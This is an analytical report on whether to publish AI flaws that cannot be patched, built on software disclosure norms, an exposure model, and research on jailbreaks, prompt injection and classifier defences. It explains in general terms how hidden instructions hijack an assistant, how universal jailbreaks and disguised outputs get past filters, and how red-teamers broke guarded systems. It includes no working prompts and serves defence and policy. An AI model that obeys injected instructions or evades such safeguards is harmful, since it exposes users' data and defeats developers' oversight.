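# AI flaws that cannot be patched, and whether incidents involving them should be published

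## What is published when an AI incident is disclosed

In computer security, disclosure means telling other people about a weakness in a system, or about harm the system has done. Security researchers have long debated how much to disclose and when, and those who favour publishing usually argue that it gets flaws fixed. Developers hurry to release an update, users install it, and attackers who read the details find fewer machines that are still vulnerable. This argument does not fit many weaknesses of AI models, because either nobody knows how to remove them completely or the fix cannot reach copies already in circulation. It is therefore less clear what is gained by publishing them.

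The argument for confidentiality is that only attackers gain from publication. This rests on several assumptions, any of which could be false even if the others are true. It assumes that publication protects people mainly by prompting a fix, and that the flaw has no fix, or none that reaches the systems at risk. It also assumes that attackers do not already have the method, or one as good, and would not soon find it themselves. Finally, it assumes that nobody else has a use for the information.

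Incident reports seem useful even when a flaw cannot be patched. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses that don't require a patch, including noticing new kinds of risk, checking whether safety measures work and pricing insurance. But the paper is about reports sent to institutions responsible for AI products or their oversight. A regulator or an insurer can read a report without it being made public, so these uses alone don't justify publication.

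### Incidents, flaws and vulnerabilities

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, loss or a breach of policy. A vulnerability is a condition in a system that could lead to an incident, whether or not anyone has exploited it. People often confuse the two, which causes much of the disagreement about publishing.

Suppose a travel agency's customer-service assistant, built on a language model, sends a customer's passport number to a stranger. The agency could publish a notice giving the date, the product and the fact that one customer's data reached the wrong person. This would disclose an incident but not a vulnerability, because readers could not tell whether the stranger tricked the assistant or an employee loaded the wrong file. If the agency added that the stranger had hidden instructions in a document the assistant was summarising, and that the assistant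 obeyed them, it would also disclose a vulnerability. A researcher who found the same weakness in a test, without exposing any customer's data, would have a vulnerability to report but no incident.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the existing channels for reporting AI problems and proposes a common form. Its broadest term is "flaw", defined as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. It defines an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations. "Hazard" and "vulnerability" have the same definition, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second.

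Longpre and colleagues' form sorts reports into real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards, based on whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. They also note that incident reports often describe both the flaw and the harm, while vulnerability reports may describe only the flaw. An incident report can therefore reveal a vulnerability, depending on what its author includes.

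Other bodies define an incident by the type of harm. The definition in the OECD's *Name it to tame it* includes disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. None of these requires an attacker, and an assistant can cause an incident by giving bad medical advice to a patient who asked an ordinary question. The argument for keeping such incidents confidential is weak, since a report of one contains no method to copy.

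### Who can change a model after release

A patch removes a vulnerability from the copies it reaches. A mitigation makes a vulnerability harder to exploit, or less harmful, without removing it. A recall withdraws a model so that nobody can keep using it. Where the model runs determines which of these a developer can carry out.

A hosted model runs on its developer's or a cloud provider's servers, and people reach it over a network. Whoever controls the servers can retrain the model, put a filter in front of it, close the accounts of people who abuse it or switch it off. Each change applies to every user at once, and outsiders may not notice it. Longpre and colleagues point out that most consumer models are hosted, that users cannot see which version they are using, and that a flaw may no longer be reproducible once the developer has acted on it.

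The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the "weights") for anyone to download, run and alter. The developer can release a corrected version, but cannot make people adopt it or delete their old copies. Some users will install the correction, but others may retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Even for hosted models, it can be unclear what "fixed" means. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. The vulnerability is the model's susceptibility to such prompts, and a developer who trains the model to refuse one prompt may leave most of that susceptibility in place. Such training is a mitigation, even if the developer calls it a patch. Longpre and colleagues observe that machine-learning models behave probabilistically and have no clear line between an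 exploited and an unexploited state. If a prompt that worked nine times in ten now works once in a hundred, it is much less useful to an attacker, but the model is still vulnerable.

Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem, because it can be hard to agree on whether a bug has been fixed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, often had to go back and forth with a vendor several times before they agreed on whether a bug counted as fixed. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team expects agreement to get harder as vendors try remedies other than patches, such as temporarily switching off part of the code. In November 2026, the team stopped basing its publication date on whether a bug had been fixed.

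### Levels of detail

A report can disclose an incident at any of several levels of detail, so "Should this incident be public?" is too coarse a question. The table lists these levels for the travel agency. The right-hand column gives the nearest items in Longpre and colleagues' catalogue of the information collected on reporting forms.

| Level of detail | What the agency would publish | Nearest items in the FLARE-AI catalogue |
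|---|---|---|
| That something happened | The date, the product, and that personal data reached a stranger | System, date and time |
| How severe it was | One passport number, one customer affected | Seriousness, how widespread the issue is, who suffered |
| General cause | The assistant obeyed instructions inside a document | Underlying technical weakness |
| Technique | How the attacker composed and placed the instructions | Adversary tactics |
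| Working prompt or code | The exact text of the document | Instructions for replicating the issue |
| Harmful output | The assistant's reply, passport number included | Supporting evidence |

Software security researchers already publish the lowest level on its own. In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing, within about a week of reporting a bug, which vendor had received the report, which product it concerned and when the deadline would expire. Announcing the trial, Willis (2025) said the team would release no technical details or code before the deadline and called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". A typical entry in the team's running list, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, lists a report about "macOS Frameworks" that Apple received on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. An attacker learns almost nothing from that, because everyone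 assumes that complex software contains vulnerabilities. Everyone also assumes that large language models can be jailbroken, so an attacker would learn almost nothing from a notice that someone had jailbroken one.

The comparison with software weakens when a disclosure includes a working jailbreak prompt. Google Project Zero (2019) defends releasing proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that a bug is real, by arguing that attackers nearly always need to do substantial further work to turn it into a usable attack. The code typically covers only one of several steps. A working jailbreak prompt often leaves much less to do, since the reader can paste it in. By the same reasoning, publishing the prompt should worry an AI developer more than publishing a proof of concept worries a software vendor.

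The levels are also closer together than the table suggests, because a skilled reader can sometimes work out the next level from the one published, and AI tools have made this easier. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the security researcher Himanshu Anand used a language model to turn published fixes for React, a popular web framework, into a working exploit in half an hour, a task that used to take experienced engineers days. He demonstrated this on only one piece of software, but it raises the question of how long withholding a prompt helps once the technique is published.

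Unlike the other material in a disclosure, harmful output need not reveal how anyone obtained it. A screenshot of a shocking answer, for example, may not show the prompt. If the output is itself dangerous, such as instructions for a weapon, fixing the model does not remove the text already in circulation. Possessing sexual images of children can be a crime even when the purpose is to report them, so the FLARE-AI form does not accept such reports and directs people to the proper authorities.

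One report can contain nearly all of these levels. The sample report in *FLARE-AI* is about extracting part of a model's parameters through its public interface. It rates the severity as high, describes the weakness in general terms, outlines the method and links to code. Each item has its own field, so whoever publishes such a report could release the severity and the general description of the weakness and withhold the rest.

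### Coordinated disclosure and the embargo

Software security handles the timing of publication through coordinated disclosure, which means telling the party able to fix a flaw first and the public after an agreed period, called the embargo. The standard account is *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* ("CVD" is coordinated vulnerability disclosure), from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Someone finds a flaw and reports it to the vendor, the organisation that makes or maintains the product. The vendor checks the report, ranks it against others and prepares a remedy, ideally a patch. Vendor and finder then tell the public, and the people who run the product install the remedy. If many vendors share the flaw, a coordinator such as CERT/CC may manage the exchange. Vendor and finder wait because a public warning with no course of action can give attackers the advantage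 until a remedy exists.

Google Project Zero recounts that before it set deadlines, its researchers had let vendors choose the disclosure date for over a decade, and that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team then began publishing flaws after 90 days, whether or not they had been fixed. By 29 July 2025 it had applied that deadline to 2,131 vulnerabilities, and only 95 had become public without a patch. The rule is easy to defend when fewer than one flaw in twenty is published unfixed, because the threat of publication produces a fix in nearly all the other cases. Applied to AI flaws that nobody can fix, the same rule would mean publishing nearly every one without a fix.

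Embargoes are getting shorter. In November 2026 Project Zero stopped allowing a further 30 days after a timely fix for users to install it. Help Net Security reports that the team will cut the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. For reports made from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a deadline of 30 days for serious bugs and 45 for others, though the company will still generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves timelines open-ended by default. Both AI companies' policies cover bugs they find in other people's software, not flaws in their own models.

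The shorter deadlines reflect a belief about the rediscovery rate, which is how fast attackers would find a flaw if nobody published it. Secrecy is most useful when that rate is low. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Anthropic reports that rediscovery is rising and that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Similarly, when Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop, he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. This evidence suggests that an embargo in 2026 keeps a flaw from attackers for less time than it did when 90 days became the custom. But neither example measures the rate, and honest reporters are only a proxy for attackers, who do not announce what they find.

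Software vulnerabilities are not always fixed as fast as they are reported. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Some of the reports were presumably recent, and projects may have fixed bugs without telling the company. These bugs are in ordinary software, where a patch is at least possible.

If no patch is expected for a flaw, an embargo on it has no natural end. A fixed deadline leads to publication while the flaw is still unpatched, and an open-ended embargo can become permanent secrecy without anyone having decided on it. When a vendor declines to fix a bug, Project Zero publishes the details and treats the bug as an ordinary defect. That rule makes sense where a refusal usually means the vendor sees no security problem. It fits poorly when a developer agrees that the problem is serious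 but cannot solve it.

AI developers have only partly adopted the software industry's routine for disclosing vulnerabilities. *Building Trust* (2024) proposed that model providers accept confidential reports, follow a public disclosure policy and list their models' known vulnerabilities. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, reports of jailbreaks go to a different address from reports of security vulnerabilities.

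### Three cases without a complete fix

Developers keep control of hosted models and can block known jailbreaks, but jailbreaks tend to return in new forms. When model weights are released, their vulnerabilities remain in copies that the developer cannot patch or recall. Some dangerous capabilities are already so widely available that a published technique may offer attackers little capability gain, meaning little that they could not already do with other available tools.

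## How a deployable fix makes publication protective

Publishing a software flaw protects people when the vendor learns of the flaw, the prospect of publicity pushes it to release a patch, and users hear about the patch and install it. If any step fails, attackers may have learned something useful while users remain exposed. This process fails for many AI flaws, but even in ordinary software it is less reliable than the usual defence of publication suggests.

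### From report to installed patch

Some reports never reach anyone who could write a patch, or reach them late. Since April 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners have used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), estimates that the company had reported 530 bugs of high or critical severity to the maintainers of open-source projects. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. The security firm VulnCheck calculated that, five months into the project, only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer. Many of the rest were presumably unchecked candidates, so part of the delay comes from taking care to verify findings before reporting them.

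Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 by the May update. Many of the reports were recent and some patches go unannounced, but Anthropic also says maintainers are overloaded and that some asked it to send reports more slowly. Bruce Schneier, in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), called the low number of patches weird and objected that the company would not release the details behind its figures.

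If Anthropic's account is right, publicity would not help much here, because it can make a company change its priorities but can't give volunteers more time. Businesses that used one of Anthropic's tools on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the difference largely to who was doing the fixing.

A patch doesn't protect users until it is running on their devices. Willis calls the delay between release and installation the "patch gap". He uses "upstream patch gap" for the period when a supplier has a fix but the companies that build on its product have not yet included it in theirs. A flaw in a graphics driver, for example, may need a fix from the chip designer and then an update from each phone maker. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's public list showed 57 fixes for flaws the team had reported that year, with a median time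 to fix of 42 days. The team did not know when 46 of these fixes had first reached a user's device. Six other reports had passed the 90-day deadline without a fix, and four of those concerned Google's Pixel phones.

Some users install the patch too late or never install it. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes research which found that attackers exploited vulnerabilities at a higher rate than defenders patched them in about nine of the 15 months studied.

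The delay is dangerous because attackers can work out a flaw by studying its patch, as Himanshu Anand did with React. Google Project Zero considers a public source-code patch usually equivalent to disclosing the flaw, since attackers have good reason to analyse it and defenders can rarely look as closely. A vendor that patches quietly therefore mostly hides the flaw from its own users. Publishing the details tells users what the patch prevents, so they can judge how urgently they need it.

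### Whether publicity speeds up the fix

In a 2006 conference paper, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, the economists and information-systems researchers Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang estimated how disclosing a flaw affects how quickly vendors patch it. They combined vulnerability records from CERT/CC with others from SecurityFocus, a website that published such reports. They found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that disclosing a flaw immediately brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

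They also found that vendors patched severe flaws faster, that open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones, and that flaws CERT/CC had not handled took longer to patch. They suggest that CERT/CC's closer contacts with vendors and the value of its analysis might explain the last result. If so, private communication also speeds up patches. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues published a journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, in 2010.

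Nobody assigned these flaws at random to be public or private, and the two groups probably differed. A reanalysis of the data, The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), found that publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than those disclosed only to the vendor. The post suggests that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, however, it concludes that privately disclosed flaws took about 35% longer to patch. The estimated difference was about 90% for low-severity flaws and 13% for high-severity ones. The model explained little of the variation, and a revised version put the average difference at 63%.

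The post may also have the direction of the effect wrong. It uses a Cox model, a standard method for studying the time until an event, in which a positive coefficient normally means the event comes sooner. The coefficient for private disclosure is positive on average, as are those for severity and open-source status, which Arora and colleagues associate with faster patching. If the post describes its variables correctly, its results seem to suggest that private reports got patches sooner. The reanalysis is therefore weak evidence either way, but it shows how much the answer depends on the adjustments. The data are also old, covering 2001 to 2003.

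More recently, vendors have met Google Project Zero's deadlines for all but a few of the flaws it reported. The team also says that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the regularity of its security updates. These are the team's own comparisons, and vendors may have been improving for other reasons. Still, together with Arora and colleagues' results, this evidence makes it plausible that pressure leads vendors to fix flaws faster.

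In nearly all of Project Zero's cases, though, the pressure came before publication, when the team told the vendor privately and threatened to publish later. This is easy to miss because arguments about confidentiality often compare publication with telling nobody. Private notice, given only to the party able to fix the flaw, can lead to a fix without informing attackers, but on its own it may not create much urgency. A deadline adds urgency if the vendor believes that the finder will publish.

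### Why the software result may not carry over to AI

Whether publication improves security depends on more than a fast patch. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a general framework for deciding whether published research will do more to promote misuse or to prevent it. They were responding to a dispute that began in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. OpenAI described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

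Critics of the decision to withhold GPT-2 also borrowed arguments from computer security. Rowan Zellers, whose team at the University of Washington had built and published a fake-news generator called Grover, argued that attackers could easily build their own and that defenders needed to understand the threat. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, defended the immediate release of his team's model on similar grounds. Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, replicated GPT-2 and published the result to show that withholding it was futile.

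Shevlane and Dafoe think these arguments often make sense for software but need separate support for AI. In their framework, how much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from each other, and whether they could use it. Their ability to use it depends partly on how much of the attack the publication contains. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made code extends this zone to people with very little skill.

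The same questions apply to defenders, who gain little from a warning about something they already know. Shevlane and Dafoe then ask how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to spread. A weakness in the fundamentals of a system is harder to remove than a superficial one. A solution that one organisation can impose spreads more easily than one that requires many people to act.

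Software vulnerabilities do well on most of these tests. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and Shevlane and Dafoe say such patches fully resolve the vulnerability. Many programs update themselves automatically, and a fix to a website can take effect at once. Attackers also have a good chance of finding software flaws on their own, so publication helps them less. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software with viruses such as HIV, for which there is no vaccine, and with nuclear engineering, where knowing how to build a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

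They argue that AI misuse is often closer to these harder cases because it exploits how people normally deal with each other. In one case they cite, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone, exploiting people's habit of recognizing a speaker by voice. Nobody can patch that habit, and most people wouldn't want to lose it. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it could require surveillance of calls and would sometimes flag genuine ones. Attackers can also adapt to a detector. Grover's developers found that after they filtered out the fake articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless they trained the detector on many of the new examples.

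Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They call their analysis preliminary, and it rests on the properties of each field rather than on measurements. They also leave out benefits unrelated to misuse, such as scientific progress and helping outsiders hold AI laboratories to account, so on their view publication could harm security and still be worthwhile.

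The argument also doesn't fully fit flaws in AI models. Shevlane and Dafoe mostly discuss AI as a tool for attacking people and institutions, whereas in a jailbreak the attacker manipulates the model itself. A developer may be able to retrain a model, but nobody can teach the public to distrust familiar voices. Their conclusion about AI research in general therefore doesn't settle whether to publish a particular jailbreak. Their questions are more useful, especially whether a fix exists and who has to act for it to spread.

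Researchers often say that publishing does little harm because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend that researchers set this argument aside and ask what they would want the whole field to do. That makes sense if the field can agree on a common rule. But a researcher who keeps quiet about a jailbreak already spreading on public forums protects nobody, whatever rule would have been best.

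A 2020 forum post, *[Link and commentary] The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, praises Shevlane and Dafoe's paper but notes that it never mentions global catastrophic or existential risks. The post's author guesses that they avoided the subject to keep the paper respectable to a wide audience, and tentatively thinks they were right to. Shevlane and Dafoe say that greater potential harm amplifies the effects of disclosure in both directions, but they don't say how much extra caution an irreversible harm would justify. A commenter on the post worried that publishing a framework like this one encourages people to tick boxes instead of thinking about a new threat. The post's author replied that the framework prompts thought and isn't a checklist, and that even ticking boxes could be better than ignoring the risk.

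Google Project Zero argues that publishing a small number of unfixed flaws has a neutral short-term effect on what attackers can do. Anyone skilled enough to turn one of its reports into a reliable attack could usually have built a similar attack from other flaws. Vendors also tend to release a patch soon after missing the team's deadline, and attackers who use a public flaw run a growing risk of detection.

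This defence depends on unfixed flaws being few, hard to exploit and soon patched. Project Zero itself says that attackers who reuse public flaws prefer those that need little further work, and many working jailbreak prompts fit that description. If the developer has no fix, the exposure also doesn't end after a few weeks.

### A simple model of exposure

The disagreement is largely about how soon attackers would find the flaw themselves and how much a fix would help. The model below uses numbers for both. It is an illustration made for this report, and its inputs are assumptions, not estimates from data.

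Suppose somebody has just found a flaw, and consider the next T months. "Exposure" here means the expected number of months in which at least one attacker knows the flaw and can use it. Under silence, attackers rediscover the flaw at a constant rate r per month, so the average wait is 1/r months. The probability that an attacker has found it by month t is 1 − e^(−rt). Adding up this probability over the whole period gives the exposure under silence without a fix:

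T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r

Publication tells attackers immediately. If a fix arrives after τ months and removes a share c of the exposure from then on, total exposure is:

τ + (1 − c)(T − τ)

The share c falls below 1 if the fix works only partly or if some users don't install it. With no fix, c is zero and the formula gives T, because attackers can use the flaw throughout.

The period is 24 months. In one scenario attackers would take two years on average to find the flaw (r = 1/24), and in the other they would take one month (r = 1). Publicity brings a fix after one month and private notice after three, and either fix removes 95% of the exposure. In the model, exposure under private notice equals exposure under silence for the first three months and 5% of it for the remaining 21.

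| What the finder does | Exposure if rediscovery is slow (r = 1/24) | Exposure if rediscovery is fast (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Silence, no fix | 8.8 months | 23 months |
| Publication, no fix | 24 months | 24 months |
| Publication, fix after 1 month | 2.2 months | 2.2 months |
| Private notice, fix after 3 months | 0.6 months | 3.1 months |

When a fix exists, publication is much better than silence in both scenarios. If rediscovery is slow, private notice is better than publication, because the developer will probably finish the fix before any attacker finds the flaw. If rediscovery is fast, publication is better, because attackers will soon have the flaw anyway and getting the fix earlier matters more. With these inputs, publication and private notice are equally good when attackers would take a little under three months on average to find the flaw.

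The advantage of publication over private notice depends on how much sooner publicity gets the developer to release a fix. The table is based on an assumed saving of two months. If publicity saved only one month, which is about what Arora and colleagues estimated, the fix would arrive after two months and exposure under publication would be 3.1 months, no better than under private notice, even with fast rediscovery.

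The quality of the fix matters most when attackers would be slow to rediscover the flaw. In that case, a fix that arrives one month after publication must remove about two-thirds of the exposure for publication to be safer than silence. If attackers would find the flaw in a month anyway, the fix needs to remove only about 4%, because silence would give little protection.

If no fix is possible, publication adds about 15 months of exposure when attackers would be slow to rediscover the flaw, but only one month when they would find it quickly. Anyone who wants to keep an unfixable flaw confidential therefore needs evidence that attackers would not soon find it anyway, as well as evidence that it cannot be patched. Telling only the developer does no better than silence, because the developer has nothing to deploy.

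The model's simplifications favour different sides. It counts a flaw as equally bad whether one attacker knows it or thousands do, which makes silence look worse than it is. It also assumes that nobody works out the flaw from the fix. If attackers could do that as soon as the fix was released, exposure under private notice would double to 1.2 months with slow rediscovery but stay at 3.1 months with fast rediscovery. The model leaves out the severity of the harm, so a month of exposure to rude answers counts the same as a month of exposure to weapons instructions.

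Its most important omission is that people who know about a flaw can protect themselves without a fix, by changing how they use the product or by no longer using it. It also leaves out the other benefits of publication that need no fix. The figures for publication without a fix therefore cover only the harms, and they cannot show by themselves that publication would be wrong.

### Who has to act once a fix exists

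The value of c depends heavily on where a model runs. People who run their own copies have to hear about a fix before they can install it, and publication can help inform them, as it does for ordinary software. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, a hosted model is like a website, because its developer can deploy a fix without users having to do anything.

Publishing a flaw in a hosted model therefore puts pressure on the developer and warns users, but it plays no part in installing the fix. The pressure matters if the developer would otherwise put the problem off. The warning lets users take precautions in the meantime, such as keeping confidential documents away from an assistant that attackers can manipulate. Notifying the developer privately, with a credible deadline, could create much of the same pressure without telling attackers how the technique works, and a short public notice could warn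 users without describing it.

If the developer's fix is complete, so that c is 1, the model gives one month of exposure under publication in both scenarios. Under private notice, exposure is 0.2 months if rediscovery is slow and 2 months if it is fast. None of this exposure comes from people failing to install an update, so publication can reduce exposure more than private notice does only by getting the developer to act sooner. A complete fix is an optimistic assumption for jailbreaks, however. If the developer has blocked only the reported prompt, c could be far below 1 even though the change reached every user.

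## Jailbreaks of hosted models: what can be fixed and what returns

A developer that learns of a jailbreak in a hosted model can block the reported prompt, block all prompts that use the same technique, or try to remove the model's general susceptibility to jailbreaks. People who call jailbreaks unpatchable usually mean that this general susceptibility can't be removed, while people who say they are easy to fix usually mean that a particular prompt or technique is easy to block.

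A developer can block a single prompt so that the exact text stops working for everyone, but this achieves little if a reworded version still works. Blocking a family of similar prompts takes more effort and rarely stops them all. No developer is known to have removed the susceptibility to jailbreaks from a general-purpose model, and some researchers argue that none can.

### Arguments that susceptibility cannot be removed

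Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a probability distribution over sentences. They score each sentence from −1 (very bad behaviour) to +1 (very good), so a model's expected score measures how well it behaves. They then split the distribution P into a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

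Here α is the weight of the badly behaved part, P₋, before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training lowers α. The main theorem is that if α is above zero, however small, some prompt lowers the model's expected score to roughly that of P₋.

The theorem assumes that the two parts stay distinguishable. However long a text drawn from P₋ becomes, its next sentence must be more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by a factor whose logarithm averages more than some fixed number β. A suitably chosen prompt then works like evidence that the text comes from the badly behaved part. The log-odds of that part start at log(α/(1 − α)) and rise by more than β, on average, with each sentence, so about log(1/α)/β sentences are enough to make the two parts equally likely. If β were 1 and α one in a million, that would be about 14 sentences. Cutting α to one in a trillion would raise the number only to about 28.

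Under further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues also prove that a protective prompt placed by the developer ahead of the user's text doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Limiting the length of each message doesn't guarantee it either, because the user can spread the attack over several messages.

The proof shows how to construct such a prompt, and the method worked on LLaMA, a family of open-weight models from Meta, but some attackers may still be unable to find one. The theorem also covers only the model itself. The developer of a hosted model can check prompts and answers with separate software and close the accounts of people who keep trying. Even a successful jailbreak may produce a useless answer, since the model can answer a question about weapons and get the chemistry wrong.

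*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two arguments that a separate software filter could not reliably block text based on its meaning. One uses Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation which implies that no general procedure can tell from a program's description whether the program will behave in a forbidden way. A filter therefore can't reliably judge every program that a user supplies or a model writes. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but point out that detecting malicious software is hard in practice too.

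Their other argument does apply to texts of limited length. Suppose a model can disguise its answer in any reversible way the user asks for, and the filter cannot determine which disguises the user can undo. Any harmless-looking answer might then be a harmful one in disguise. The filter would have to either block every answer, which is the only way to catch all the harmful ones, or allow every answer. Glukhov and colleagues add that a user with enough knowledge can assemble something harmful from individually harmless answers.

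These are worst cases, and real attackers get less accurate answers when they disguise an attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss for two attacks on Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's models. The model normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy even less.

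A filter that reads both the prompt and the answer also has information that the second argument assumes it lacks. Glukhov and colleagues can reply, using Rice's theorem, that the instructions in a prompt may be too complicated to analyse. But they want developers to treat the problem as one of computer security, where people routinely control access and monitor users to manage risks they can't eliminate.

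Both papers offer evidence that a developer is unlikely ever to be able to guarantee that no jailbreak exists. They offer much less evidence about how much time and skill it will take to find the next one, which matters more for deciding whether to publish a jailbreak.

### Prompt injection

The travel agency's assistant followed instructions hidden in a document, an attack known as prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the person writing the prompt wants the model to break its developer's rules. In a typical prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that the model will process for somebody else, such as an email or a CV. The harm from an injection depends largely on what the model can access and do, whereas the harm from a jailbreak often comes from the answer the attacker receives.

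In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a warning by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research. In SQL injection, a website's database runs text from a visitor as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, whoever wrote it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

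This argument depends on how current language models work, and it might not apply to a different design. It also explains why blocking known phrases fails, since attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C recommends limiting the damage instead. For example, a model that reads emails from strangers shouldn't have access to any tool that its owner wouldn't let a stranger use. Businesses that build products on a model can take this precaution without waiting for the model's developer.

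### Blocking a family of jailbreaks

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) accepted in *Rapid Response* that no defence was fully robust. Attackers had publicly broken one of the best defences within hours of its release. The researchers therefore asked how well a developer could block a family of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

Researchers took six known jailbreak strategies and gave each defence as few as one successful example per strategy. A language model produced 1,000 imitations per strategy, which the researchers used to retrain a filter that checks prompts before the main model answers them. They tested the result with GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models. On average, the filter reduced the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%, and of variants it had not been trained on by 93.6%. Retraining barely increased the number of ordinary requests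 it refused.

This was strong evidence in 2024 that a developer could do more than block one prompt. But the researchers chose the variants in advance, so they did not test what a determined person would do after being blocked. After a 93.6% reduction, an attacker whose variants had worked half the time would still succeed about once in 30 attempts, though on a hosted service the failures might attract attention. The method also requires the developer to notice successful jailbreaks, which the researchers assumed it could do.

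Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are models that judge whether text is harmful. They are trained around kinds of content, so developers don't have to wait for a jailbreak to appear before building a defense. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution" listing permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. They used language models to generate training examples from it, including translations, paraphrases and imitations of known jailbreaks. One classifier checked each prompt, and another checked the answer as it was generated and could stop it partway through.

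Sharma and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in one domain, such as chemical weapons. They focus on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert would need accurate help with many steps and couldn't easily spot mistakes, so a jailbreak that failed on half the steps would be far less useful.

In the main test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a single jailbreak that got sufficiently detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests. A more practical version reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

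Anthropic then invited the public to attack a system guarded by the classifiers for a week in February 2025. Anthropic's summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days, but in the last two days four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told the attackers at once whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Criminals would have neither advantage, but they could keep trying for more than a week.

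Further tests exposed two classes of attack that got past this design. Cunningham and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, replaced the prompt classifier with an "exchange classifier", which judges each answer together with its prompt. To reduce computation, they later added a first stage that screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In the final version, the first stage uses the main model's internal signals and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

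The table gives the results. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
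| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The trend looks good, but the counts are small. If the final version were as vulnerable as the exchange classifier, testers would have found one vulnerability or none nearly half the time. Even at the earlier design's rate, they would have found that few about 12% of the time. Both figures assume the queries were independent, which they weren't. The questions, rewards and guarded models also changed between tests.

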